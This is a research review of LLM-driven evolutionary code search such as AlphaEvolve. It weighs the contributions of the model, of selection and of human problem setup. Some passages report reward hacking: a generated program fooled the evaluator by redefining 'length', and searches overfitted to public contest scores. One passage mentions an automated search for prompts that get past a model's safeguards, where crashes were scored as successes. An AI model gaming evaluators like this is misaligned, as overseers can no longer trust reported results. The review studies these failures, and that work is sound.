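When a system like AlphaEvolve finds a better program, the improvement could come from the language model that wrote it, the selection of the earlier programs it was based on, or the people who set up the problem. Researchers can separate these contributions by removing or replacing one and running the search again. Most have done this on mathematics problems and programming contests, where scoring a program takes little compute. Few of the experiments involve training a neural network, so their results may not carry over to optimizers and loss functions.

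### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues tested five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve. One repeatedly asked the model to improve the first program instead of building on later ones. The other four left background information out of the prompt, used only small language models, limited edits to a single function, or stopped the system from improving its own prompts. All five did worse than the full system. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar open-source system, also credits the combination of parts rather than any single one.

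The version without evolution lacked both selection by score and the chance to build on earlier programs, so it can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether the model learns from the scores in its prompt or just imitates the good programs there. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) tested this on five tasks with two small OpenAI models. One version of the search kept the best earlier programs in the prompt but removed their scores. Another kept the scores but chose the earlier programs at random. Higher numbers are better.

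| Task | Full search | Scores hidden | Random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimization | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Packing hexagons | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Solving a differential equation | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Fast convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Hiding the scores from the model made almost no difference, while showing it random programs lowered the result by 9 to 46%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model picks up patterns from good programs and makes little use of the scores.

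The first result supports this better than the second. A random sample leaves most of the best programs out of the prompt, so even a model that used the scores perfectly would have had worse programs to work from. A fairer test would put good and bad programs together in the prompt, with and without scores. The DiscoPOP search came closer, because GPT-4's prompts included its earlier losses whether they were good or bad, and withholding the scores did make the results worse. The two findings are compatible, since scores should help a model more when the good programs haven't already been picked out.

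### What changed in 121 recorded searches

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied the edits made during 121 search runs of 100 steps each. The runs used four systems of the AlphaEvolve type and five language models. The tasks were six mathematics problems and ten programming-contest problems, none of which involved designing a training component. Another language model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types, such as bug fix, pruning or a change to the core algorithm. Its labels matched a person's exactly on 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits.

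The most common edits changed only constants, but other types were more likely to help. The odds of a better score were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm, 1.61 times as high for edits that made the same computation more efficient, and 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside software library. If other edits succeeded 20% of the time, these ratios would mean success rates of about 28%, 29% and 47%. The 3.58 ratio is based on only 104 edits.

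Tuning constants accounted for much of the late progress on mathematics problems. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and used a standard tuning method to try 24 settings of their constants. For 13 of 15 programs, this equalled or beat the best result of the whole run. In one case the run had ended at 0.521, but tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. The language model had found a useful structure, then spent many steps adjusting constants, which a much simpler method does better. In the search for Lion, by contrast, changing only AdamW's constants did clearly worse than changing the formula, so this result may not hold for optimizers.

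The models also often restored deleted code. About 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted, typically five steps before. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. This looks more like forgetting than deliberate retesting, although retesting can make sense because an idea that failed in one program may work in a later one. The winning program was usually only a few edits away from the starting one (a median of six in mathematics and four in the contests), so most proposals did not contribute to it.

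To see how much luck was involved, the researchers took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, and the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Some drop is expected because the originals were the best of many attempts. The prompts made fairly good programs likely, and selection kept the exceptionally good ones.

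Selection can also keep the wrong program when the search overfits to its score, the same kind of failure as meta-overfitting on a proxy task. In the programming contests, the search used a public score, but private tests decided the result. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems that the researchers rescored. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

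### Searches with little or no selection

Chen and colleagues generated two million random optimizers without selection, and none matched AdamW. Language models do far better under similar conditions. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared elaborate search systems with two simple methods. One asks a model for many independent solutions. The other works in rounds, each time showing the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. Both methods use the scores only to choose the final winner.

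With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematics problems, and the method with rounds did so on six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. The method with rounds also beat AIDE, a specialized system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions, where the programs do train models.

The kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, was a clear exception. AlphaEvolve's published answer is 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a narrow win or loss means little. But if ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate selection were essential, the simple methods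 should have lost to it badly.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Jiang and colleagues, where random earlier programs did so much damage. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and they may also differ in how closely the model had to follow the programs it was shown. A model can ignore bad examples if it writes a new program from scratch, but not if it has to edit a bad parent program. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

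In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) more directly compared 12 simple search systems with a method that makes independent attempts to improve one starting program, giving each the same number of tokens. On each of five tasks, several of the 12 did better than the independent attempts, so building on earlier results can help, but the best systems varied with the task and the model.

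Candidates also became more alike as these searches went on, but keeping the population more varied did not reliably improve the results. The quality of the first 15 candidates was a better predictor of success. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore spent part of the budget on independent attempts and started the search from the best of them. This raised the final scores of three established systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, by 2 to 21% with the same total budget. It seems that a search seldom recovers from poor early ideas, which come almost entirely from the model's existing knowledge.

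### Changing the language model

Keeping the selection rule fixed and swapping the model measures the model's contribution more cleanly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning, packing items into bins and writing prompts. Models that solved a task well in a few direct attempts usually also did well in the search, but some models that were almost equal at first ended with very different results.

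The models that did best made small, frequent improvements to the programs they received. Proposing more unusual solutions gave no general advantage and helped only when the search was already concentrated in a promising area. Frequent improvements and a good final score are partly linked by definition, though, because a search that improves more often tends to end with a higher score.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with mixed models is more convincing. They paired two models with similar direct ability, one of which was worse at improving existing solutions, and let the worse one write a growing share of the proposals. Results fell steadily in route planning and bin packing, and less consistently in prompt writing. The selection rule stayed the same, so the change of proposer must have caused the decline. The experiment can't show exactly which difference between the models was responsible,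 and all 15 models are old by the standards of late 2026.

Better information can also improve proposals. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that 100 steps of AlphaEvolve-style search raised a score only from 0.791 to 0.797, and suggests that a lack of good ideas was a likely bottleneck. A system that researches a question before writing code raised the score clearly further. That system also has an agent for fixing errors and can edit several files at once, so research may not explain all of the improvement.

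### Hints, problem statements and scores

People influence the proposals before a search begins. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for one packing problem includes expert advice, for example to consider placing circles at the corners and edges of the square. With this prompt, it found the best known packing in three of three runs. When Gideoni and colleagues removed nearly all the advice, it succeeded in one of three. The evidence is only six runs, but it suggests that comparisons between systems can mislead when one gets better hints.

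Reformulating the problem can help much more. On a problem from Fourier analysis, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered more functions and was easier to optimize. Every method, including independent sampling, then reached 0.3482. This human reformulation produced a gain more than ten times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

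*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* shows how much of this work users do. Google's in-house experts took months to learn which problem statements suit AlphaEvolve. For kissing numbers, for example, it did better when they asked for a program that improves an existing arrangement of spheres within a time limit than when they asked for the arrangement itself. Eleven outside mathematicians then used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. They usually started with short runs, checked what went wrong, and changed the problem before starting a long one.

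One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. A score that only counts the cuts gives no credit for a set that almost works, so the search had nothing to guide it. The mathematician proposed partial credit for slicing most of the edges, and AlphaEvolve's developers suggested a large penalty for missed edges. In another experiment, a program got a false result from the evaluator by defining a new kind of list in which "length" had a different meaning. One participant said that a search that seemed to be doing well was often cheating. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much each of these corrections helped.

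The MLSys 2026 kernel contest gives a rough estimate of how much human guidance adds. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Baidu divided the work between people and agents. People defined the goal, built the tests and collected good reference kernels. They also switched models or programming languages when progress stalled, and made the final decision on every kernel. The agents wrote the candidates, adapted the reference code, interpreted speed measurements and suggested further experiments. The team also ran a fully autonomous search on the same tasks. The table shows speedups over the contest's baseline.

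| Kernel | Agents with human guidance | Autonomous search |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68 | 14.54 |
| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | 18.05 | 3.81 |
| Gated DeltaNet, reading a prompt | 13.70 | 1.03 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| Gated DeltaNet, generating text | 1.12 | 0.83 |

The guided kernels were 1.35 to 13.25 times as fast as the autonomous ones, two of which were slower than the baseline. However, the autonomous kernels came from a different search system, which ran for only 10 to 40 rounds per kernel, and either difference may explain some of the gap. The kernels are also for running trained models, so they would not speed up training.

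Human guidance did not prevent every error. The contest software normally checks each kernel with three random trials, which missed a rare mistake in the kernel that chooses tokens. The team found the mistake only after submitting the kernel.

### A search over trained classifiers

One of these studies is much closer to the design of training components. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search tried about 2,500 designs, and each had to be trained before it could be scored.

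Both designs that the researchers kept used an idea the researchers had also developed themselves. These probes score a text by its highest-scoring token instead of averaging over the whole text, so a long harmless passage can't hide a short harmful one. Taking a maximum over parts of a text is an old technique. AlphaEvolve's best probe and the researchers' own best probe were statistically tied.

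Some of the apparent progress was luck. Probes trained from different random starting weights score differently, and Kramár and colleagues think much of the large early gain came from selecting probes that happened to score well. They reduced the problem by training each design several times. Any search over optimizers or loss functions carries the same risk, whereas many mathematics problems have exact scores. Selection is less reliable when scores are noisy, so the quality of the proposals should matter more.

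Kramár and colleagues advise users to track measures that the search is not optimizing. They ran a small search first, looked for measures that lagged behind the fitness score, and fixed the cause before running a larger search. In a related search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing reply as a success. The researchers changed the score to count a missing reply as a failure. They found that building and repairing such an evaluator takes considerable work, even when the search is automatic.

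### Does the model work toward the goal?

These results could mean that the language model writes programs to achieve the goal, or that it produces familiar ideas that suit the general topic and selection finds the ones that work.

The trace studies mostly support the second reading. Hiding the scores from the models made little difference, and the models often restored what they had deleted and spent many steps on small changes to constants. In the optimizer speedrun, too, nearly all the agents arrived at the same published techniques.

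Independent sampling only partly fits the view that the model supplies familiar ideas and selection supplies the rest. The ideas are familiar, but picking the best of a modest number of attempts is often enough, so the model's proposals must account for most of the result. Random mutation never produced proposals nearly this good.

The best evidence for the first reading comes from individual cases with stronger models. Kimi K3 calculated new coefficients for Muon to meet an aim it had stated, and a Claude agent worked out why a promising kernel was slow and fixed it. POISE's proposals changed when the researchers asked for shorter answers. These cases suggest that recent agents can work toward a stated aim, but they don't show how often agents do so or how much of a search's success depends on it.

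An experiment could distinguish between the two readings by making familiar ideas fail. Suppose an evaluator reverses the sign of every second gradient before the optimizer receives it. With a steady gradient, Adam's running average would shrink to about 5% of its usual size and keep changing sign, so training would make almost no progress. Reversing those gradients again would fix this. Researchers could tell the model about the reversal in half of the prompts and collect its first proposals before scoring any of them.

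A model working toward the goal should add the remedy when it knows about the reversal, while one that only repeats familiar ideas would suggest variants of AdamW or Muon in both cases. The researchers could then continue each search twice with the same number of proposals, choosing parents by score in one run and at random in the other. The first proposals would show what the model contributes on its own, and the difference between the two continuations would show what selection adds.

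The strongest models of late 2026 would probably recognize this trick, so a serious version needs a change that has no published remedy. It should also train each candidate with several random seeds, because a weak candidate could do well on a single seed by chance.
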